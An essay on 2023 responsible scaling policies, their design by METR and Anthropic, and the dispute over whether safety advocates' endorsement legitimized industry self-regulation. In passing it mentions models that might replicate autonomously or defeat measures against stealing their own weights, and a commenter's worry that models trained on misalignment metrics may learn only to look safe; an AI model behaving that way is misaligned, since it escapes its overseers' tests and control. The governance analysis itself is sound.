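# Safety advocates' endorsement of responsible scaling policies and the charge that it legitimized industry self-regulation

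## What responsible scaling policies are and who backed them in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, several people known for warning about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence endorsed responsible scaling policies (RSPs), documents in which an AI company states which model abilities would require which safeguards. Critics argued that this support weakened the demand for binding law by making self-regulation, in which companies write, interpret and enforce their own rules, look adequate. The supporters replied that company policies were a first draft of such law.

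"Scaling" here means making models more capable than any before them, by adding computing power or improving training methods. The worry behind an RSP is that a developer may end up with a model that has a dangerous ability before it knows how to handle one.

### The five components

The standard description of the idea is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post of 26 September 2023. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and at the time it went by the name ARC Evals. In its definition, an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present safeguards, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those safeguards improve. A promise of this shape has come to be known as an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays or pauses if it is not.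 METR thought a good RSP should have five components:

- Limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would show further scaling to be unsafe, or quite possibly unsafe.
- Protections: the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response: what the developer will do if a model passes a limit and the safeguards cannot catch up quickly, including whether it is prepared to pause.
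- Accountability: how outsiders can verify that the developer is keeping its commitments, how third parties can criticise them, and what stops the developer from changing them in a hurry or in secret.

METR's example was a model that could help make biological weapons. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous pathogen already, but the fear is that a model could walk an untrained person through the laboratory protocols. The limit would be a test result showing that a model can do this. For protection, the developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get the model to help with such a weapon. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's restrictions.

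Evaluation means testing for the ability regularly and early enough to act on the result. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. A developer that could not prevent theft would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop building models with that ability until its security was good enough. A developer with both protections could keep offering the model, and METR expected the dangerous ability to arrive together with valuable ones, for instance in medical research. Accountability means that people outside the company can check whether it took these steps.

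The scheme depends on its tests. If an evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the policy won't trigger the safeguards meant for it. METR conceded that the science of such evaluations was very new, and that it could not promise tests that would reliably catch the warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

METR also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling despite its commitments if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

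### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) covers only catastrophic risks, defined as disasters that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic left bias, misinformation and privacy to its other work.

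The structure comes from biosafety levels, the US government's graded precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a tier of safeguards matched to a level of model capability, though people also use the term for the models themselves. ASL-1 is for systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model. ASL-2 is for models with early signs of danger, such as one that might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its current model, in this tier and thought its rivals' models probably belonged there.

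Either of two findings would put a model in ASL-3. One is that access to the model would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. The other is an early sign that the model could replicate itself autonomously, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate over a listed set of tasks. The ability counts even if it appears only after extra training that costs less than 1 per cent of the original training. Anthropic included this proviso because a thief could cheaply train away a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, so the tests have to measure what the model knows and can do without that habit. The misuse threshold was much less precise than the autonomy threshold, because it relied on the word "substantially" and on evaluations that Anthropic was still developing with outside experts and described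 as fundamentally difficult.

Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would have security strong enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights and even a state could not do so without significant expense. Before deployment, world-class experts would red-team the model, meaning they would spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to extract anything that significantly enabled a catastrophe. Companies had promised red-teaming before, but Anthropic also promised to withhold the model if the experts succeeded.

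Anthropic planned to run its evaluations every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of real concern. With that safety margin, a model that narrowly missed the trigger would be tested again before it reached that level. The factor of six was a target, since Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a firm upper bound on what a model can do.

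If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training, analyse the result and decide for itself which of three responses applied. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If Anthropic concluded that the test had been too conservative, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training.

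In September 2023, Anthropic's policy did not define ASL-4. Anthropic committed to defining it before first training an ASL-3 model, to defining ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on. It reasonably explained that biosafety levels describe organisms that exist, while the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built. Still, this meant the policy set out details only one level ahead. The announcement, *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), added that ASL-4 might require methods of assurance that were still unsolved research problems.

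The board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that would eventually choose most of the board's members. Anthropic would publish each change before acting on it, and a Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the trust every quarter. The policy also had an escape clause, narrower than METR's. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic said it could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. Of METR's five components, version 1.0 is weakest on accountability. Its eight procedural commitments include an anonymous channel for reporting non-compliance and the publication of test results "where possible", but no independent audit. No one outside the company could veto amendments, and Anthropic has since made many,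 including what it called a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.

### What governments had asked for

When RSPs appeared in 2023, governments were already collecting promises from AI companies. In July of that year, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out eight voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

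The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models for dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, and to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased weights, reward people who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market.

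*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, pointed out that the companies making the White House commitments had not explicitly said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could test a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its word. An RSP is meant to fill this gap with if-then commitments. Anthropic described its ASL-2 measures as overlapping substantially with the White House commitments, so its September policy mainly added ASL-3 and the promise to pause.

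The White House called the voluntary commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

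The British government described something much closer to the RSP itself. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which it published on 27 October for the international summit at Bletchley Park the following week, lists "responsible capability scaling" first among nine processes. A company following this process would assess risks before developing or deploying a model, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold and adapt them to each stage of deployment. It would also prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, share its risk assessments with governments and other companies, and accept both internal controls and outside verification.

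The British list went further than Anthropic had by including a practice of informing the authorities whenever a model reached a threshold, and by offering independent audits as an example of outside verification. But the government stated that the paper should not be read as policy that must be enacted, and that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) records that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published safety policies that same day, after the Technology Secretary had asked for them in September. So less than six weeks after Anthropic published the first RSP, a government was presenting the policy's basic design as good practice for all frontier AI companies.

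### The endorsers and their interests

METR is one of four names that recur in the dispute. It had been consulting with several parties on RSPs and had given Anthropic what the company called substantial advice. METR has a professional interest in RSPs because they cannot work without evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which METR specializes in.

Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, and by 2023 he headed the Alignment Research Center, the "ARC" in METR's old name. METR credited him with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview from that autumn, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentioned that Christiano also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had to consult the Trust before changing its own RSP.

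Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Karnofsky (2023) opened *We're Not Ready* by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote "RSPs are pauses done right", which appears on the *Responsible Scaling Policies* topic page of LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument took place.

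All four had some tie to the company that published the first RSP. The ties were public. Karnofsky disclosed his in the opening lines of his post, and METR and Anthropic thanked their collaborators in print. These ties do not make the four wrong, but they meant that a reader in 2023 could not treat their approval as independent, and some readers did not. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wondered how far his conflicts of interest explained his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause.

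The word "endorsement" covers several things that these people did, and the charge against them differs for each. Some of them helped write the policies. Anthropic developed its autonomy tests in consultation with Christiano and METR, and METR thanked Karnofsky and its own Chris Painter for help with the framing and language of its post. Christiano told Patel that he had been pushing AI companies to adopt such policies, and Karnofsky wrote that he had spent much of the preceding months helping with that effort. A person can advise a company on how to be more careful without saying publicly whether its precautions are enough.

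On 24 October, Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good RSPs could dramatically reduce risk and that even a preliminary one like Anthropic's reduced it meaningfully. Three days later, Karnofsky called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people who did not share his fears. Both also wrote in these posts that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. Hubinger's title, *RSPs are pauses done right*, makes the strongest claim of the three, because it sets RSPs against the halt to training more powerful models that many other safety advocates were then campaigning for.

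The evidence that the advocates recommended RSPs to governments is weaker. METR hoped that field-tested RSPs would give regulators practices to start from and experienced people to hire, and Christiano suggested to Patel that they could serve as an input to regulation or a model for it. The UK Government (2023) did consult Christiano, naming him among the outside experts who reviewed its discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI, but that paper was separate from the list of company processes. The clearest case of someone presenting an RSP to governments is *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), which Anthropic's chief executive delivered at Bletchley on 1 November. If governments concluded that company policies were enough, they had heard about Anthropic's policy from the company itself.

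### The edit of 26 October

METR rewrote part of its post a month after publishing it. METR said in a footnote that it made the change because readers worried the post would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause, even if the world could reliably achieve one.

METR's original text from September had worried them. It introduced RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes from AI. METR wanted to help companies adopt policies that prevented dangerous situations without being unduly burdensome or holding up development when it was safe. It also described RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry.

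In the late October version, METR replaced the middle ground with "broad appeal" and cut the line about undue burdens from the introduction. It now claimed that widespread adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce risk relative to "business as usual", a much weaker claim than calling them the most promising path. It added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, that it had designed RSPs as a first step for safety-concerned companies and not for policymakers, and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, then or later. It also softened the September statement that an RSP "should be" a strong and reliable signal to the public that a developer will notice danger and react to it, to say that it "should ideally be" a signal of how likely the developer is to do so.

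The September text already described RSPs as a testbed for future rules, including standards, third-party audits and regulation, so a careful reader would not have concluded that METR opposed legislation. But the introduction did not say that RSPs were inadequate without legislation, and METR edited it to say so. The edit came late for anyone in government who had already taken up the idea. METR's own post cited a California state senator's press release and a speech by the UK Technology Secretary as examples of politicians discussing responsible scaling, and the British list of recommended practices came out the day after the edit.

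## The charge that the endorsement lent credibility to self-regulation

Other critics shared the worries that prompted METR's edit. They argued that RSPs are weaker than they look, but that respected safety advocates vouch for them anyway. On this view, officials cannot tell a strong policy from a weak one, so they take the advocates' word and either write the weak version into law or put off legislating because the companies seem to be managing. The conclusion depends on every one of these steps, but the critics wrote at length about weak policies, a fair amount about what the advocates had said, and little about how officials think or legislatures behave.

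### Campos's comparison with ordinary risk management

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 October, made the most detailed case that the policies were weak. Siméon Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, and several months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. He liked some ideas in RSPs, such as requirements a company must meet before it may continue, but he thought other industries already had better ways of carrying them out.

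Risk management, as Campos describes it, means showing that a risk is below an acceptable level. The organization sets that level, lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each failure would be, and changes the project until the estimates fall within the limit. It then keeps monitoring and reports to the people who bear the risk. Not knowing the risk counts as a failure, so a developer that barely understands its system will struggle to show that it is safe. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs with a theoretical rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers began making such estimates when they still understood accidents poorly, and Campos thought AI experts could do the same.

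He set METR's five components beside ISO 31000, the general guidelines on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization.

| METR's component | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos finds missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Criteria for how much risk, and of what type, the organization may take | Any stated likelihood, and so any argument that a model that passes its tests is safe |
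| Protections and evaluation | Analysis of each risk, then comparison with the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including those that arise when capabilities interact |
| Response | Treatment of the risk | A target level that the safeguards must reach |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before deployment (Anthropic promised them afterwards) |

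By Campos's own account, most people working on EU standards consider ISO 31000 weak, and risk experts in the medical device industry consider it extremely weak. The standard lets each organization choose its own risk limit, so an AI company could comply by setting a very high one. But outsiders would then have a number to object to, which is much of what Campos wanted.

His main complaint was that RSPs contained no such numbers. Anthropic's policy described an ASL-3 model as unlikely to persist on its own in the real world or to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant one chance in 10, in 100 or in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic could show that the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and he found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarmingly high. Vague words also protect a company afterwards, because if it calls an event unlikely and the event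 happens, nobody can tell whether it managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

The capability thresholds have the same problem. One possible limit METR had offered was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only a tenth of them. METR had not tied its threshold to any level of risk, so there is no way to answer.

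Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers around him for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and their answers were several times higher than 1 per cent, up to 5 per cent. He did not say how many people he asked or how he chose them, so the figures are weak evidence. Companies have since released far more capable models without such a disaster, though a few years without one can't refute a probability that small. His plan for getting better estimates is more useful than the estimates. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts, and the panel would use a published method to estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that China or Russia steals an ASL-3 model.

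Campos called METR's escape clause the "white knight clause", since a company would invoke it to save the world from worse companies. He argued that every AI company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they must be at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta and Mistral would say they are preventing a concentration of power. METR's requirement that the company notify the state authorities did not reassure him, since a government alert enough to act on the notice would not need the company to step in. He thought the clause was "effectively killing commitments", though he was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

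Akash Wasil, whom Campos thanked for feedback on the essay, was more forgiving on this point. In a comment on Hubinger's "RSPs are pauses done right", he wrote that Anthropic was right to admit it would break its policy if a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. He thought no company could solve the problem of racing competitors alone, and that a company writing an honest policy would acknowledge this.

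Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it implies, before anyone has run the safety test, that the result will allow the developer to scale. He wrote that "catastrophic scaling" would be the right name if the risk of catastrophe was 1 per cent.

Campos's essay was harsh, but the remedy he proposed was mild. He wanted companies to rename the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and begin each one by stating that the company made its commitments alone and in the middle of a race, that it cannot show they are sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. Each document would also point to a second one containing stricter rules that would be sufficient, which companies would promise to follow if all their large competitors did the same under reliable enforcement. METR's edit the next day included part of the disclaimer, but METR kept the name.

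### Other doubts about the policies

Several critics found the policies weak for reasons that don't depend on the ISO comparison. In a LessWrong comment on *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a post about METR's announcement, Joe Collman pointed out that an if-then commitment covers only the dangers a developer notices. Capability tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they can't show that it is safe without a much deeper understanding of how models work, because the testers may not have thought of the right test. METR had conceded that its tests might miss things, but Collman wanted the point made "in giant red letters".

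In the same thread, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected companies to define measures of misalignment (a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend), train their models to do well on them, and end up scaling models that had only learned to look safe. A later commenter, who still welcomed RSPs, wrote that it had turned out that nobody knew how to write one that would predictably avoid being either far too aggressive or very weak.

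Wasil wanted promises that a company could clearly break. He thought a good RSP would name the tests and give the scores at which scaling stops and at which it may resume, and that Anthropic's policy fell well short of this. Hubinger, answering a similar complaint from someone else, called the policy's conditions for pausing "very clear". He has a point about the ASL-3 commitments, which Anthropic could plainly fail, for example by deploying a model after red-teamers had extracted something dangerous from it. Wasil's criticism is fair for ASL-4, because Anthropic had promised only to write the definition in time, and he noted that it could keep that promise by publishing almost anything. Even so, he gave some weight to a prediction market's 35 per cent chance that Anthropic's security commitments would force a pause of at least a month.

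Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, reviewed the safety policies that six companies had published for the Bletchley summit and gave each an F. His review, published by MIRI as *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), ranked Anthropic's policies best, closely followed by OpenAI's, and Meta's worst. Soares wrote that there was no responsible scaling of frontier AI at that time, because any technical step towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk.

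Soares also objected that companies planned to scale by default and gave vague conditions under which they would stop. He would have preferred them to promise not to scale unless they really needed to, and to list what would count as needing to. He didn't want governments to rely on companies' assurances that they were being careful, and proposed that panels of independent actuaries assess how much risk each company was imposing. He also wanted governments to limit computing power, monitor chips, halt the development of better chips, and plan for when the leading companies say they cannot safely continue while smaller groups are close behind.

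Soares's criticism still gives little support to the wider charge. He argued that the policies were inadequate, but he did not argue that praising them would weaken the law. He called it good for companies to start writing down conditions under which they would pause, and he thought asking them for safety policies was a fine step, though much less important than others.

Some supporters told Campos that these were first versions and would become more ambitious over time. He asked for an example from any industry of that happening within five years. The best he could think of was aviation, where it took decades and many crashes. The record so far supports him, at least on pausing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according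 to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### What the advocates said and left unsaid

Critics objected to what the advocates had left out when they endorsed RSPs. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), published on 24 October, was the angriest version of this criticism. Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI company, and a colleague there directed Control AI, which campaigned against RSPs around the summit. He and Gabriel Alfour claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that without a stop there was more than a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying. They wrote that these people were much more vocal about RSPs than about those beliefs. They called this lying, and accused Christiano of "the loudest silence".

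The insult rests on an argument about who sets the policy agenda. When Leahy and Alfour argued for a halt, people told them that most of the safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They thought METR's phrase "pragmatic middle ground" had a similar effect, and that the AI companies used this framing against them. If they are right, the endorsement could do harm before any official had read an RSP, by making a halt seem too extreme for respectable people to discuss. Their account is the closest the 2023 critiques come to first-hand evidence that the endorsement changed what people in power heard, but it is thin because they identify neither the officials nor the meetings.

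Christiano replied on LessWrong that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher on friendly terms with many of the accused, thought that many of them believed measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10 per cent. If so, they were not concealing the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the advocates to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it could pass, and who is dishonest only if they hide their preference for $20.

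Hubinger went further and made almost the statement that Leahy and Alfour were demanding. He wrote that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years if he had one. He still opposed asking governments for a generic pause. He thought that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that climate change was real, and that pressure on them to endorse an end to economic growth had hurt it.

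These replies answer the accusation of lying, at least for Christiano and Hubinger, but not the milder complaint about emphasis. Collman, who thought the talk of "lying for personal gain" was silly, still objected that METR's wording made a halt sound unreasonable without arguing against one. Greenblatt conceded that METR should have said the matter was not obvious, and admitted he might be underestimating the ripple effects. METR dropped "pragmatic middle ground" two days after the essay appeared.

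Wasil made a better version of the complaint about emphasis, without accusing anyone of deceit. He feared that supporters would advertise RSPs by describing what a good one could do, while the existing ones were vague. He would have been more sympathetic if METR, Anthropic and Hubinger had said that they would love a moratorium, a licensing regime or a federal agency to monitor risks, and that RSPs might be useful in the meantime. He also denied that calling a proposal unrealistic was a neutral forecast, because the more often groups like METR and Anthropic say it, the less realistic the proposal becomes. Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* partly met Wasil's request by stating that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, but it came a month after METR's launch.

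### What officials would do with the policies

The critics' argument that misleading publicity would lead to bad policy depended on a prediction of how officials would react. Campos predicted that companies would push hard for a weak version of RSPs, on the grounds that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation. He thought officials would struggle to distinguish it from a strong version, because the two differed in details that nobody had quantified. He also expected officials to like the message that they did not have to choose between capability and safety. Wasil, too, expected policymakers to form an overly optimistic impression. Both men based their predictions on how a busy reader would interpret the documents, and neither cited an official who had been misled.

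The summit produced one example of how such a misreading could happen. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave Anthropic's submission 82 per cent and Google DeepMind's 75 per cent. Anthropic did particularly well on responsible capability scaling, as the only company that had yet published a policy. Soares gave the same two companies an F. The Centre was scoring how well the submissions met the British government's requests, while Soares was judging whether the policies would keep people safe, so the grades do not contradict each other. But an official who saw only the 82 per cent could easily mistake it for a safety grade.

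The critics had different harms in mind, and Wasil worried about the burden of proof. A government that built its rules on RSPs might let companies keep scaling until an auditor showed clear signs of danger, whereas in other high-risk sectors the company has to show that its product is safe. Once in law, that arrangement could be hard to reverse. He granted that governments may find it easier to require something an industry already does. Another commenter saw a difficulty in requiring companies to show that their models are safe, because the evidence for a larger model's safety may be available only to someone who has built it.

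Collman distinguished two uses of an RSP that public discussion tended to conflate. He thought it might be a sensible policy for one company or country to adopt alone, though he was very unsure. He considered it obviously inadequate as a target for global coordination, because the remaining risk would be much too high. A company acting alone can excuse a modest policy by pointing to its competitors, but that excuse isn't available to governments writing rules for the whole industry.

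Remmelt Ellen, an organizer in the AI safety community, objected to the whole approach in a later comment under Christiano's post. He read Anthropic's policy as letting the company keep scaling until its own staff and trustees considered the risk of catastrophe high enough to stop. He did not believe anyone could manage the risks of further scaling, and he thought Anthropic had invented its own framework while ignoring established ones. He argued that if companies lobbied governments to enforce that framework, the result would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. It would also create a perception of safety and distract from efforts to prevent harms that were already growing.

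Ellen's objection complicates any test of the charge. If a legislature writes the content of RSPs into law, that is evidence against the fear that RSPs would delay legislation, but it is also the outcome Ellen considers harmful. Campos and Wasil fall somewhere in between, since both would have welcomed a law much stronger than the existing policies but feared one that copied them.

### Critics who wanted law on present harms

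Another group objected to voluntary measures but took no position on RSPs or their endorsers. On the first day of the summit, several of the few civil-society participants signed a joint statement, which appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). The signatories included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They wanted governments to address harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, instead of concentrating on frontier models.

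They said companies should not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework", and asked governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones that would require independent testing, establish liability and let regulators impose sanctions. They wrote that experience had shown that enforceable mandates work better than self-regulation, and cited aerospace, cars and the life sciences as industries where safety rules had helped innovation.

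A broader complaint than Campos's is that even an RSP with a number for every risk would let the company decide which risks to count. Anthropic's covered only catastrophes. In *Figuring on Biggering*, the science policy scholar Stilgoe makes a related point about the word "scaling". He argues that a technology can become dangerous through the way it spreads in society as well as through its technical power. Facebook, for example, posed very different risks as an app in a Harvard dormitory and as a service with billions of users. He concludes that governments cannot simply adopt the companies' framing in their policies.

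### Hubinger's reply to Campos

Hubinger answered Campos within a day. He found the essay frustrating because almost all of it was about whether current RSPs were sufficient, and he agreed that they were not. He thought they really disagreed about how RSPs would affect later regulation, to which Campos had given "one small throwaway paragraph". Hubinger thought that enacting RSPs now would make it easier to enact better rules later. He expected AI's growing economic impact to create repeated opportunities for legislation. He understood Campos to believe that AI would advance too fast for anyone to revise the first set of rules.

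Campos's argument did depend on time being short. He expected the risks to rise soon, and he thought supporters of RSPs were assuming, without evidence, that governments could update their regulations before then. The two men agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both considered the existing policies inadequate, and Campos would have supported making an extremely ambitious version law.

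If Hubinger is right about what the disagreement is about, the comparison with ISO 31000 cannot settle it. A policy that falls short on every row of Campos's table could still give a legislature a draft to improve on, while a much stronger policy could do harm if it persuaded a legislature not to regulate. The flaws Campos found would still matter, but mainly if officials overlooked them or copied them into law.

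Hubinger overclaimed when he said that no one's disagreement depended on whether RSPs were sufficient, since Collman objects to RSPs as a global target because of how much risk they would leave. Wasil's question was close to Hubinger's but more carefully stated. He asked how RSPs would affect government regulation, compared either with doing nothing or with putting the same effort into advocating something else. RSPs could easily be better for regulation than doing nothing and still be worse than the alternative advocacy.

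Hubinger's reply also has a gap. He was defending the enactment of RSPs, and a legislature can amend a weak law, but the charge also concerns governments that enact nothing because the voluntary policies seem to be working. Later opportunities to legislate are of little use if the demand for law has faded by then. Whether voluntary promises weaken that demand depends on how industries and legislatures behave, and neither man offered evidence about that in their exchange.

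## The defence that company policies were a first draft of law

Christiano had made his support for RSPs depend on whether they would help or hinder regulation, the question that Hubinger and Campos left open. He wrote in October 2023 that he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, and that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they would make it harder. He thought voluntary policies could not replace law because some companies would never adopt one, those that did would lack adequate oversight, and the public ought to demand more safety than companies were likely to choose. He also thought a sufficiently competent state would already have been regulating AI.

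Even the most optimistic estimate in Christiano's post, that a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, assumed government regulation. When a commenter called this wild, he explained that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", with export controls on countries that refused to take part. The sentence giving the estimate doesn't mention governments, so a reader could easily have thought it described what companies might achieve alone.

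Karnofsky wrote that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than companies' own policies. If the decision were his, the world would already have paused AI development, along with production of the most useful chips. He hesitated to campaign for this because he feared it would lead to only a partial pause. Some countries might stop while others carried on, or governments might ban large training runs but allow every other kind of improvement, in which case progress could jump when the ban ended. He thought a moratorium passed by the US legislature with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought a moratorium based on executive orders, which the next president would probably overturn, would be bad. He had low confidence in both judgements.

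### How a company policy could help a legislature

The endorsers proposed four ways in which voluntary policies would lead to better law, and the most developed was using the policies as a testbed. Rules that depend on testing models must settle many details, such as which tests to run, how often, and which safeguards each result should require. Companies can try out answers faster than a regulator can. METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. Outsiders would then compare the policies and find their faults while the developers learned from running the tests, until several companies had practices that worked. METR did not expect regulators to simply copy these practices, since outsiders would probably want higher standards.

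Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) later showed how much there was to learn about testing for the biological weapons danger in METR's example. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they succeeded, but nobody can safely run it. A laboratory could instead set them similar tasks with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert stand in for the model over a chat service, see where novices get stuck, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about biology. A model that does badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it would be one. Most testing in 2024 consisted of such questions. A legislature that wanted to require a test in 2023 would have had very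 little experience to guide its choice.

Practice with immature tests can also teach the wrong lesson. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger's essay of October 2023, compared AI testing to neuroscience, where researchers measure reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, then publish the results as findings about attention. The commenter wrote that many of them admit over a beer that they have no idea what attention is, and feared that AI test results would give the public and the field itself a similarly inflated sense of understanding. Hubinger replied that developers could already test what a model can do, that he had said plainly that nobody could yet test whether it was safe, and that any hopeful story about AI has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. He defended his own candour but did not address what a regulator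 would conclude from passed tests.

The second mechanism was information, because Christiano thought a record of existing practice could inform or justify a rule. If one company secures its models to a certain standard and stays in business, its competitors will find it harder to tell a legislature that the standard is impossible. He also expected the policies to build momentum for the idea that safe development might require serious precautions.

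Karnofsky relied most on the third mechanism, a wider coalition. He described three groups who would never support an immediate pause: people who found the risks far-fetched, people who thought developers would solve the problems in time with help from more capable models, and people who cared more about keeping the United States ahead. All three could accept a pause that took effect only if a test showed danger, because anyone who expects the danger never to arrive gives up little by promising to stop if it does. Karnofsky thought that getting people to agree that a pause needed preparation at all was the most valuable step, and that they could revise the conditions later.

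Campos complained that this compromise offered nothing to people more worried than Karnofsky. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution, which he thought was the most likely way to make progress as things stood. Another commenter thought he was underrating the public, because recent surveys suggested that a strongly enforced global pause would get quite a lot of support. Someone else doubted that this support would survive the job losses and stock market falls that would follow if governments also stopped chip development for a decade. If voters were more willing to accept strict measures than officials and executives were, Karnofsky was making concessions to a group that campaigners could perhaps have outvoted.

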